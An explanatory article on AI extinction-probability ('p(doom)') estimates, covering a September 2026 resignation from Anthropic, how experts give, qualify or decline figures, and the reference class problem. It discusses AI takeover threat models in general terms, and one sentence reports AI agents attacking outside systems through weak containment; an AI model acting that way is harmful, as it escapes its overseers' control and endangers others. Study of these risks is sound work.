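# Machine learning experts who decline to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI

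## What an AI extinction probability is and how it became public

An AI extinction probability is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will kill every human being. People in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have shared such estimates for years, calling them p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The estimates range from zero to above 99%. Some prominent machine learning researchers and computer scientists give no figure. Several of them argue that nobody has any basis for one, while others say only that the chance is close to zero. Few people outside the field noticed the difference between those two answers until September 2026, when an estimate from someone inside an AI company reached a mass audience.

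### The September 2026 episode

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

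Two colleagues backed him the same night, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported all three statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. Many headlines left out that qualification, but the Hindustan Times printed it in full in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Hubinger was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", but he gave no percentage.

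Coxon gave only a deadline, and the number came from Hubinger. Several outlets confused the two. The Canadian newspaper L'Express reported that Coxon himself put the chance at 10% within ten years. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, made the same mistake in the headline and also changed the date to 2030, but credited Hubinger correctly in the text. The South African site Briefly, in *Shut It Down*, wrongly identified Hubinger as the employee who had left. Even Shendruk (2026), a careful critic, quoted Hubinger accurately in *Stop trusting the extinction math* but a few lines later restated his words as a chance of destruction "by 2030".

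A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over those ten years, the chance of extinction before the end of 2030 is only about 4%, so a writer who keeps the 10% figure but moves the deadline to 2030 more than doubles the near-term risk. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly. He also gave only a lower bound, so "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

Some people took the figure as grounds for action. The radio station Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Others suspected that the figure was marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon replied in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left the company two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a fair reply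 for himself, but it doesn't cover Hubinger, who still worked there. It also doesn't address a separate complaint about the number itself, which would apply even if everyone involved were sincere.

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the writer mainly asked where the 10% had come from, and compared the trading of such estimates to late-night talk in a student dormitory. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worried that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company will take it for an expert measurement, though nobody has ever observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reissued a 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities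 are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). In a new preface, they told policymakers that these numbers, unlike almost every other forecast they meet, come from no validated model or method.

Many people who estimate the probability of extinction also doubt that such estimates have a sound basis. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, agreed that nobody knows and asked what a sensible estimate would even look like. Hinton also told CNN, in remarks that appear in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". He still gives an estimate, usually 10% to 20%.

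### What p(doom) covers

The term "p(doom)" probably dates from 25 May 2009, when a programmer named Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members discuss reasoning and the dangers of AI. It stayed for years among the forum's users and AI researchers, who often used it half-jokingly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls a workshop near San Francisco where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom). The term came into general use in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, began to warn the public about AI, and in December the New York Times introduced its readers to the number as Silicon Valley's grim new statistic.

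The term p(doom) developed as shorthand in forum comments and has never had a fixed definition. In its broad sense, it means a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control or prospects. Permanent rule by machines would count, even if nobody died. Extinction is the narrower event, so a consistent person's probability of extinction cannot exceed their probability of existential catastrophe, and it may be far lower.

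Speakers move between the two senses, often without saying so. Unlike most writers, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) specifies in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared Hubinger's figure with results from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers and found them close. But Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans, while the survey's question also included "similarly severe outcomes".

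Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has given different probabilities for different senses of "doom". In May 2023 one newspaper reported that he saw a 50% chance of doom. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023), published the same day, gave his estimate for an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He had not changed his mind between interviews. In a post the month before, he had put about 50% on humanity somehow having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% on an AI takeover.

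Christiano's phrase "within ten years of building powerful AI" brings in another ambiguity, since the clock starts only if someone builds it. A probability like that is conditional: it holds on the supposition that something else happens first. Hubinger's figure is unconditional, because it already includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in the next decade. Write $E$ for extinction and $S$ for the building of superintelligence before some deadline. The two kinds of number fit together as

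$$P(E) = P(S)\,P(E \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(E \mid \text{not } S),$$

where $P(E \mid S)$ is the probability of extinction given that superintelligence exists.

The same calculation works for doom in the broad sense. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, puts his p(doom) at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. A reader who accepts that figure, sees a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and ignores every other route to disaster would have an unconditional p(doom) of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Someone who shares Irving's view of the danger but is certain that superintelligence will arrive in that time would say 50%. These two people would look like opponents on a list of p(doom) values, though they disagree only about how fast the technology will develop.

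Bengio reached his much-quoted 2023 estimate of 20% in a similar way. He started from a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

Estimates can also depend on what people do about the danger. The software engineer known as 15, founder of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, puts the probability of extinction by 2100 below 1% because he expects humanity will always find ways to intervene. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. That statement, which appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, is conditional and includes no number, so readers can't tell from it how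 likely Christiano thinks extinction is.

### Two readings of a probability

Much of the disagreement over Hubinger's 10% is about what a probability is. On one reading, it is a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* uses road deaths as an example. More than a million people die in traffic collisions each year, out of a world population of about eight billion, which gives a yearly risk of roughly 0.01%. Anyone can check the count, but the article adds that the result isn't any particular person's risk, which depends on age, country and how much the person drives. Calculating a frequency also requires choosing which cases to count. The set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one is called a reference class.

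On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief, or credence. A football fan who says that Arsenal have a 20% chance of winning this season's Champions League is saying how confident she is. She isn't reporting a count, since this season, with these players and this draw, will happen only once. Roughly speaking, she should be willing to pay about £20 for a ticket worth £100 if Arsenal win. Her belief may rest partly on frequencies, such as how often strong English sides have won before.

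Hubinger's 10% can only be a degree of belief. Axios reported that inside an AI company a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, and imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. The comparison explains why the public was frightened, but it also presents a degree of belief as a frequency, because people are used to hearing aviation risks as frequencies based on a century of flights. Shendruk is right that p(doom) is not a statistic in the sense of a frequency, and few who give such numbers would claim it is. Her objection doesn't settle the harder question of whether a degree of belief based on so little data deserves anyone's attention.

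Some extinction risks can be estimated even though extinction can happen only once. A writer in the South African magazine Stuff notes that the chance of an extinction-sized asteroid striking the Earth can be estimated from how many such asteroids have hit the Moon, a calculation Jean-Marc Salotti made in 2022. Nobody has found an equally obvious source of data for estimating the risk from AI.

When there are no past cases to count, a listener may judge a probability by the forecaster's record. A superforecaster is someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. In an example from Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, if such a person gives many different events a 17% chance each, about 17% of them happen. The record describes the forecaster's judgments as a group and can't guarantee any one of them. Researchers have compared superforecasters' extinction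 estimates with those of AI experts, a comparison that requires numbers from both groups.

### Who is missing from the lists

Published comparisons of experts include only people who gave a number. Shendruk's article has a table of five names under the heading "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". It lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at ">0%", which excludes almost nothing, but a researcher who explained at length why no figure would be honest would not be listed. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, looks at charts of survey answers that run from a fraction of a percent to 100% and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Such charts leave out experts who think the question is unanswerable and so disagree with everyone who answered it.

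Lists of these estimates could misrepresent expert opinion, because there is no reason to assume that the people who decline to give a number do so at random. If most of them think the danger is remote, the lists make experts look more worried than they are. The lists could err in the other direction if some of those who decline are frightened but unwilling to give a falsely precise number.

An expert's probability can also be missing for more than one reason. Here, refusing means declining to give any probability of AI extinction, or any upper or lower limit on one. A researcher who calls the chance negligible has not refused, because "negligible" is an estimate even without a figure. Coxon neither refused nor called the chance negligible. He told CNN there was a very real possibility that AI would soon enter a phase in which everyone might die, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in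 *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*. He gave no percentage, and some journalists attributed his colleague's to him. When a researcher has considered the question and still declines, there is no colleague's figure to substitute, and the missing number could mean a low probability, a range too wide to state, or no opinion at all.

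## Declining to answer, calling the number meaningless, and saying near zero

When an expert won't give a percentage, an interviewer can often find out why by asking whether she would accept that the chance of AI killing everyone this century is under 50%, or under 1%. An expert who accepts "under 1%" has an estimate, whatever she said earlier about numbers. If she rejects even "under 50%", she is probably frightened. If she won't accept or reject either limit, she has refused to give an estimate. Interviewers seldom ask this follow-up, so readers usually have only the expert's first answer, which tends to be one of roughly five types.

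| Answer | What it commits the speaker to | Question that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| No number at all | Nothing about the size of the risk | Would you accept under 50%? Under 1%? |
| The question is too ill-defined to answer | "Doom", or its deadline, has no clear meaning | What about every human being dead because of AI before 2100? |
| Numbers exist, but nobody should rely on them | The evidence falls short of what a decision requires | What evidence would be enough, and what would you do in the meantime? |
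| Near zero | An upper limit, which needs a defence | Is it closer to one in a hundred or one in a million, and by when? |
| A number, with the remark that it is a guess | A loosely held degree of belief | Which other figures would you call wrong? |

People often give two of these answers in the same interview, so the types describe statements better than they describe people.

### Giving no number

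Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who studies what goes on inside neural networks, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. He declined because he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and because he thinks the habit of demanding instant figures makes them seem more important than they are. His reply, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, suggests that he has an estimate he isn't sharing, but doesn't indicate whether it is high or low.

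Geoffrey Hinton also gave no specific number in a CBS interview published on 25 March 2023. Brook Silva-Braga asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and said only that it was "not inconceivable". The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* transcribes the exchange and concludes that Hinton might or might not put the risk above 1%, or above 10%, and might not want a figure on the record.

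That caution was sensible. Hinton still worked for Google at the time and may have had reasons for reticence that had nothing to do with probability. By April 2024 he had left, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave his estimate of the risk as 10% within twenty years. He may have changed his mind, but anyone who had classified him as unworried in March 2023 would soon have had to revise that.

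Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, came close to refusing to give an estimate in August 2026. "It's not zero," she told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, and she said anything beyond that would be guessing. Her answer and Hinton's "not inconceivable" gave slightly more information than Nanda did, but they rule out only a probability of zero and are consistent with both one in a billion and 99%.

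Ibrahim is just as unwilling to predict good outcomes. She didn't accept Elon Musk's claim that money won't matter by 2036, and said she doesn't think anyone can really predict what the future will look like. This is some evidence that she distrusts long-range forecasts in general and wasn't avoiding an awkward question about her employer's product. But she signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same seriousness as nuclear war, and she still thinks it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

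### Objecting to the question

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, has worked on automated reasoning for almost fifty years. He appeared on Doom Debates, whose host, Liron Shapira, regularly asks guests for their p(doom). In Shapira's published transcript, *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, Vardi replied that p(doom) isn't a well-defined concept "because doom is not a well-defined concept". He said there could be many different dooms, and suggested asking instead whether humanity will still be here in a thousand years. Economic growth of 2.1% a year for that long would multiply output about a billion times, and Vardi doubted that the Earth could sustain such spending. An answer to his question would cover war, climate and everything else, so it couldn't serve as a probability for AI alone.

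An interviewer can easily test this objection by naming an event and a date in the question. Vardi partly did this himself when he discussed the possibility that AI might decide to do away with people. He said we would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology get that far, and though he couldn't say it was impossible, he called it "very unlikely". So he does have a loose estimate for at least one kind of doom. The LessWrong post on Yudkowsky favors ranges over phrases such as "very unlikely" because different people mean different things by them. Vardi's phrase could mean 5% or 0.01%.

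Vardi also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. This is consistent with thinking extinction very unlikely, because even a small chance of a large enough loss can deserve a lot of attention. With 8.3 billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone comes to an expected 8.3 million deaths. Signing the statement is therefore weak evidence about a person's probability estimate, and it doesn't imply that Vardi's is higher than he says.

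Shapira has complained that more than a third of his guests fall outside the range of 10% to 90%, either because they get stuck on what a probability is or because they offer something like 0.1%. These two kinds of guest need different replies, though both may exasperate a host who thinks the danger is severe. A guest who offers 0.1% should give an argument for the figure, but if a guest doesn't understand the question, Shapira should explain it more clearly.

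### Objecting to what people do with the number

Some critics accept that people can produce extinction probabilities but think nobody should rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this about using them in policy. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said something similar to CNN in September 2026, in an article that Scripps News republished. He called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", which he thinks is fine in casual conversation or perhaps a debate, but he thinks legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

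Xing's standard for a number depends on how it is used, so he could consistently have a private estimate and still object to putting it in a bill. He thinks an AI's attempt to build a lethal virus would more likely fail than succeed, because the steps have to happen in the right order under the right conditions. This judgment covers only one attempt by one route, so it isn't an estimate of the probability of extinction.

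Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the clearest example of someone who rejects the number but fears human extinction from AI. He co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and public lists put his p(doom) above 95%. In a thread on X, he complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop using parties to trade made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. He thinks people use the number socially like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think calmly about the underlying facts. He also thinks most people lack the basic training in calibration, or matching probabilities to outcomes, that they would need to give a meaningful number.

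He complains that a single figure doesn't show how someone expects AI to develop, and people who give the same number may have entirely different expectations. He also argues that a useful probability has to be conditional on what people do, because an unconditional p(doom) mixes the danger of the technology with a forecast of how well humanity will respond.

He also has a complaint about the scale. Yudkowsky describes these beliefs as rough log-odds, and says that forcing intuitions into that form may do violence to one's own mind. If $p$ is the probability of an event, its odds are $p/(1-p)$ and its log-odds are

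$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The log-odds scale is useful because it separates the effect of an action from the starting level, so a person can believe that a treaty would halve the odds of disaster without being able to say what the odds are. Halving the odds always subtracts $\log 2$ on this scale, whether it lowers the probability of extinction from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to about 67% or from 2% to about 1%. When another forum member suggested that Yudkowsky had encouraged the use of p(doom) by writing about survival in terms of remote log-odds, Yudkowsky replied that his essay was about fighting for changes in log-odds and had never tried to give an absolute number.

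Yudkowsky suggests asking instead for the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that would prevent extinction. One commenter on the post asked whether he meant a United Nations treaty, American regulation, or something a single company could do. Another pointed out that every policy leaves some chance of extinction, so Yudkowsky would have to say whether he wanted one that left a 50%, 10%, 1% or zero chance. Someone in the same discussion defended asking for the probability of an AI takeover, saying it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing that risk.

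The commenter is right that "prevent" conceals a probability. The policy question is still worth asking an expert who won't give a number, because she can answer it without claiming more precision than she has. The writer of the post allows "nothing" as an answer, and an expert who says no policy is needed reveals a low estimate, while one who wants a worldwide halt to development reveals serious concern.

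Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN, in the article that Scripps News republished, that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them. She was discussing predictions of extinction, and she wasn't objecting specifically to numbers. Her criticism applies as much to Coxon's deadline, which had no percentage, as to Hubinger's figure. She may also refuse to give a probability, but that remark doesn't show that she does. She also pointed out that nuclear facilities aren't connected to the public internet, which makes one route to disaster harder but doesn't determine the overall probability.

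Gary Marcus wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do anytime soon. He also called Coxon's firsthand account of the thinking inside two AI companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". Talking Points Memo summarized him as finding the warning too alarmist about dates but "not implausible", which extends his word "plausible" to the extinction claim. The site's own writer, not Marcus, wrote the passage in the same article that ridicules extinction probabilities. Marcus's quoted words neither reject quantification nor call extinction plausible, though a hasty reader could think they do both.

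### Saying near zero

Grady Booch, an American software engineer, gave an extreme near-zero answer in December 2023. He compared the probability of AI doom to that of all the oxygen in his room spontaneously moving to one corner and suffocating him. This is physically possible, but an ordinary room holds more than $10^{26}$ oxygen molecules, and the chance of finding all of them in one half of the room at a given moment, let alone one corner, is smaller than one in $2^{10^{26}}$. No forecast about human affairs could justify odds like that, so Booch was presumably using a figure of speech for "don't worry about it". At least one list records his answer as "c. 0%".

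Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has since founded AMI Labs, also thinks the risk is remote. Axios reported in September 2026 that he said any guess about p(doom) was a wild one, but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These views are consistent, since someone who has no idea how many fish live in a lake can still be sure, from the lake's size, that there are fewer than a billion. But LeCun likewise needs a reason to think the risk is low. An expert who thinks the evidence supports no conclusion about the size of the risk can't also use it to show that the risk is negligible.

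A flat "no" is harder to interpret than either of these comparisons. In October 2025 the website The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). The headline question doesn't ask for a probability, so someone could answer no because they think the chance is one in a million, or because they think it is one in two hundred and other problems matter more. Those two people agree for some purposes, but their probabilities differ by a factor of 5,000.

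### From a remark to a percentage

LeCun's entry in lists of p(doom) estimates shows how a secondhand figure can spread. TechRadar reported in April 2024 that he put the chance of AI doom at "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The article doesn't quote him or date the comparison, and it refers readers to a list for other people's estimates. At least one later table cites TechRadar as its source for LeCun and uses the article's publication date as the date of his estimate. The campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* also includes the asteroid comparison. It places his estimate just below that of a panel of superforecasters and just above the yearly risk of a shark attack.

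The "<0.01%" listed for LeCun doesn't match his asteroid comparison. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century, or 0.0001%, which is a hundredth of the listed ceiling. If Ord is about right and LeCun meant his comparison literally, his probability was below 0.0001%, so "<0.01%" is true but makes him sound far less confident than he was.

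The probability also depends on the period it covers. The asteroid risk accumulates at a roughly steady rate, so at one in a million per century it would take ten thousand years to reach 0.01%. PauseAI ranks the values in a single column, although it warns readers that they are hard to compare because people define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon.

Changing the benchmark would change the number again. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) pooled estimates of the odds of human extinction from asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and biological weapons, among other causes. The weighted arithmetic mean was 0.00539%, and the weighted geometric mean was 0.000365%, about fifteen times lower. Someone translating "no likelier than the usual ways the world might end" into a percentage would have to choose between the two means with no guidance from the speaker's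 words.

LeCun's nuclear comparison allows a far higher probability than the asteroid one. If by "nuclear holocaust" he means a full-scale nuclear war, and he gives that a 10% chance this century, "a lot less likely" might mean 1%, which is ten thousand times the upper limit set by the asteroid comparison, taken literally. If he means a war that kills everyone, and he puts that at one in a thousand, "a lot less likely" might mean one in ten thousand, which is the figure on the lists. He didn't give a probability for either kind of war. The two remarks also don't show that he has become more worried, because each sets only an upper limit, and someone who thought the risk was exactly zero could have made both. An interviewer could clear most of this up by asking what chance he gives a nuclear holocaust, and over what period.

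Headlines can have the same effect as lists. The headline of Forlini's (2026) Fortune interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, applies "zero concerns" to extinction. In the article, LeCun uses the phrase about recent incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems, which he blamed on badly designed containment. On extinction, he says he isn't worried "at all". That describes his attitude rather than a probability, and most people who never worry about asteroid impacts would agree that the chance of one isn't zero.

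Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, appears on at least one list at 10–90%. The range comes from a 2022 essay about what would happen if developers built transformative AI very soon. Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over, meaning anyone below 10% or above 90%. This suggests that his own estimate was somewhere in that range, but the list presents his thresholds for overconfidence as a forecast and omits the essay's assumption that AI arrives very soon.

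An estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been repeated without its condition and with a date fourteen years too late. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes him on extinction within a year of something like human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Legg said this in a written interview in May 2011, but one public table gives the date as May 2025, which is when somebody looked up the page. A reader of that table would take it for a recent view from the head of a leading laboratory's work on general AI, but Legg gave the answer before most of modern deep learning existed.

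Converting a statement to a symbol can also lose information. The same table lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, at ">0%" because he said in a February 2024 interview that the risk was worth researching really carefully. Sam Altman has the same symbol for describing a risk "big enough to take seriously". A chance of one in a trillion would count as ">0%", but it wouldn't fit either man's description. Their words are more informative than the symbol, though they could still mean anything from a fraction of a percent to well over half.

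### Numbers offered as guesses

LeCun and Hinton both said in September 2026 that estimates of AI doom are wild guesses. LeCun then made a comparison that makes the risk sound small, while Hinton's usual figure is 10% to 20%. People who call an estimate a guess are describing the evidence behind it. They can still hold that estimate, whether it is high or low.

Hinton has also said which figures he would reject. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he calls the probability of AI taking control "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%" and claims that pretty much all the experts can agree on that. They don't, as LeCun and Booch show. In the BBC interview of 9 September 2026 where he called 10% not unreasonable, Victoria Derbyshire pressed him on whether he really meant it, and he replied simply, "Yes," as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*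 (2026) reported. He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

Hinton reasoned that humanity has never created beings that may soon be smarter than itself, so nobody knows what will happen. On this view, someone who says 1% is claiming to be 99% sure that things will turn out well, and he thinks nobody has grounds for that confidence. LeCun could answer that not knowing what will happen doesn't make every frightening possibility 10% likely. They disagree about what probability to start from when evidence is scarce, and calling both estimates guesses doesn't resolve that disagreement.

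In October 2026 Hinton explained why he gives numbers. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes his interview with the Guardian, in which he said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he said. On that account, 10% and 20% both serve as warnings of a serious risk, much as 1% would for a bus, so a reader who takes the difference between 10% and 20% as information has misunderstood him.

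Hinton's usual figure of 10% to 20% isn't quite his own opinion. In June 2024 he told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He said he didn't give that number because other people thought the risk was lower, and that his usual figure was plausible once he took everybody's opinions into account. Averaging that figure with his colleagues' own estimates would therefore count their views twice.

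## The argument that AI extinction has no reference class

Hinton and LeCun have both called estimates of AI doom guesses, but neither explained at any length why nobody could do better. Narayanan and Kapoor did, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2024 essay that they reissued in October 2026. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An estimate of a risk is usable only if it comes from a record of similar past cases or from a model that people have good reason to trust.
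2. No past cases resemble AI extinction closely enough.
3. No theory supplies a trustworthy model of it.
4. So any estimate of the probability of AI extinction is a guess.

They also consider forecasters who report only a degree of belief, and reply that this excuses the forecaster from explaining the number but doesn't give it any better support. They object to governments acting on such guesses, but don't mind academics or companies making them. In the preface to the October 2026 reissue, they add that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises an expert panel on AI run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. So their argument depends on AI extinction being unlike the other things people forecast.

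### How close the past cases need to be

Most everyday estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of drivers in the same city, and can narrow this reference class to people of her age or with her type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no class is ever clearly correct and that the analyst chooses by intuition. They write that AI extinction has no reference class, but immediately add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". They rank coin tosses as the easiest to predict from past experience, followed by car accidents, where switching datasets might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to predict, and AI extinction is harder still.

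Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, is less troubled by events that look unique. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him on Grexit, the possibility that Greece would give up the euro. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so a Greek exit seemed to have no precedent. But Tetlock notes that it would have been a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, and a forced currency conversion. A forecaster can find out how often each of those has happened and use those frequencies as a starting point.

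Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI extinction is far more unusual than Grexit. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

Grexit was also easier to forecast because Tetlock's classes include both failed and successful negotiations, which gives a rate between 0 and 1. Any class of past events that might have ended humanity contains no human extinctions, so a forecaster who wants a rate above zero has to count a different outcome, such as the extinction of other species, or rely on an assumption she made before looking at the record.

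### Whether this is a problem for every probability

Philosophers have known about the difficulty since at least 1866, when the English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people who have tuberculosis. If John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, one statistic is a reason for his doctor to send him to Madeira and the other is a reason not to, even though both may be accurate.

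Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Smith's doctor would look for records of English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira. That advice is less useful for AI because nobody has built a superintelligence, so the narrowest class is empty and the forecaster has to choose a broader one. A superintelligent AI would be a new technology, a piece of software, and arguably a new intelligent species, and the forecaster can't use Reichenbach's rule to choose among those classes.

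In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem arises in some form on every major interpretation of probability, not just for people who define probability as frequency, as some philosophers had thought. Someone who defines probability as degree of belief can avoid it by permitting any consistent set of beliefs, but then the theory gives Smith's doctor no guidance. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) takes up Hájek's point that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts ought to constrain it. A defender of Hubinger's 10% therefore can't dismiss Narayanan and Kapoor by saying that the figure was just a degree of belief.

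Hájek's result is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If an estimate were worthless whenever nobody could name the one correct class, car insurers' estimates would be worthless too. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem with their concession about degree, but they then need to show that the plausible classes for AI extinction give estimates that differ too much for any of them to be usable.

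Insurers also have the advantage of making many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem in that situation, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million policies can discover that it has been overcharging young drivers in the countryside, and change its classes. AI extinction is a single case, and if it happened, no one would be left to revise the classes.

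### How much depends on the choice of class

A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace makes it possible to measure how far the classes disagree. Suppose that each member of a class has the same unknown chance $\theta$ of causing a disaster. Before looking at any cases, Laplace treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ cases without a disaster, the probability that the next one causes a disaster is

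$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta(1-\theta)^n\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^n\,d\theta} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The fraction on the left is the average value of $\theta$, with each value weighted by how well it predicts the clean record. With no cases, the rule gives one half, and each harmless case lowers the estimate.

One possible class for AI is general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, which change much of an economy. Assume there have been 24. Another is software systems, for which 10,000 is an arbitrary but modest count. Freitas-Groff, whose pooled odds of extinction from asteroids and other causes came up earlier, uses a slightly different starting assumption for inventions. It gives more weight to values of $\theta$ near 0 and 1, which changes the formula to $0.5/(n+1)$.

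| Class | Cases without extinction | Laplace's rule | Freitas-Groff's starting assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AIs | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 (assumed) | 3.8% | 2% |
| Software systems | 10,000 (assumed) | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Changing the starting assumption halves the answer in the lower two rows, while changing the reference class from technologies to software divides it by almost 400. The answer also depends on the count. A historian who recognised only 15 general-purpose technologies would get about 6%, and one who recognised 40 would get about 2%. The count is even less certain for software, because nobody knows whether to count products, versions or installed copies. Someone who counted a million systems would get a probability of one in a million.

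The low figures also make a clean record look more reassuring than it is. If each general-purpose technology had a 10% chance of ending humanity, there would still be about an 8% chance of getting through 24 of them unharmed ($0.9^{24} \approx 0.08$). Freitas-Groff runs a similar check on inventions that would have seemed threatening in advance, and finds that 24 of them could each have carried a risk of about 17% before a clean record became less than 1% likely. There is also a selection effect, because people can only compile such a record if nothing has killed everyone, so it would be clean even if the risks had been high.

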